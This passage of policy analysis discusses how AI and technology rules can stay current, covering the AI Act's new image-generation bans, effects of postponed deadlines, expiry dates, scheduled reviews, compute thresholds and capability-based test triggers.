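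Another part of the amendment did respond to technology. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Their wording should continue to work fairly well as technology changes, because they include a flexible standard. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such material, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the regulation links to the state of the art. Better filters will therefore raise the requirement without another amendment.

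Kaplow's test leaves out a drawback of the postponement. In Fagan and Khan's model, people prepare less for a law when they expect it to arrive later. The model assumes that they want the law to succeed, so a company that would rather avoid the duties has even less reason to prepare. A business that had hired staff and tested its hiring software by early 2026 spent money sooner than it had to, while one that had done nothing got 16 more months. Both may now wonder whether the December 2027 date will be postponed too.

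### Expiry dates, reviews and capability triggers

Legislators who expect a rule to become outdated can give it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. Supporters of temporary laws, whose work Fagan and Khan summarise, say these laws let lawmakers learn from the first version before they write the next. An expiry date also means that the rule's supporters, rather than its critics, have to get a new vote.

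That shift is dangerous if the rule prevents serious harm. Since 2007 the US government had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, under a law that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Nobody had shown that the plants no longer needed protection. Kamin's *Legislating crisis* describes a similar problem in the federal budget, where Congress schedules an unpleasant event to force itself to act and then goes from one crisis to the next.

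Expiry dates are therefore better for rules whose absence would do little damage, such as a requirement to label chatbots in a particular way. Dolan could still sue for carelessness if a rule on drug advice lapsed, but there might be nothing to replace the power to block a dangerous model.

A scheduled review avoids this risk because the rule stays in force during the review. The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's list of banned practices every year, and the 2026 amendment refers to that duty when it adds the new bans. But a review may come late or lead to nothing. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent after campaigners had won a court order.

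Stricter deadlines might not help much. Farber finds in *Racing the clock* that deadlines often speed up lawmaking only modestly and can make decisions worse. A legislature could at least require the agency to publish a decision to keep, amend or repeal the rule, with reasons. If the agency published nothing, a court could then order it to publish that decision.

Lawmakers can also tie a duty to the technology itself. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs the strictest supervision if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the Commission can change that figure without a new statute. The figure is easy to check, but the level of ability it corresponds to changes as training methods improve. If the calculations needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold two years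 earlier with a ninth of the calculations, well below the threshold.

A regulation could tie a duty to a direct measure of the technology's ability. For example, it could excuse a chatbot from asking about other medicines once it caught 99.9 per cent of dangerous combinations in an official test. The duty would then end when the technology made it unnecessary, with no need to amend the regulation. But developers might train their models to pass the test, so the agency would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. A question-and-answer test also wouldn't show whether an agent would buy the wrong medicine.

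Broad measures of ability are probably more useful for deciding when to review a rule than what it should require. Epoch AI estimated that its index was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, a review after every 10-point gain would come about every eight and a half months, and sooner if progress sped up. If reviews came every two years, the index would rise 28 points between them. The agency would still need a pharmacist to check whether chatbots had become safer for someone taking warfarin.
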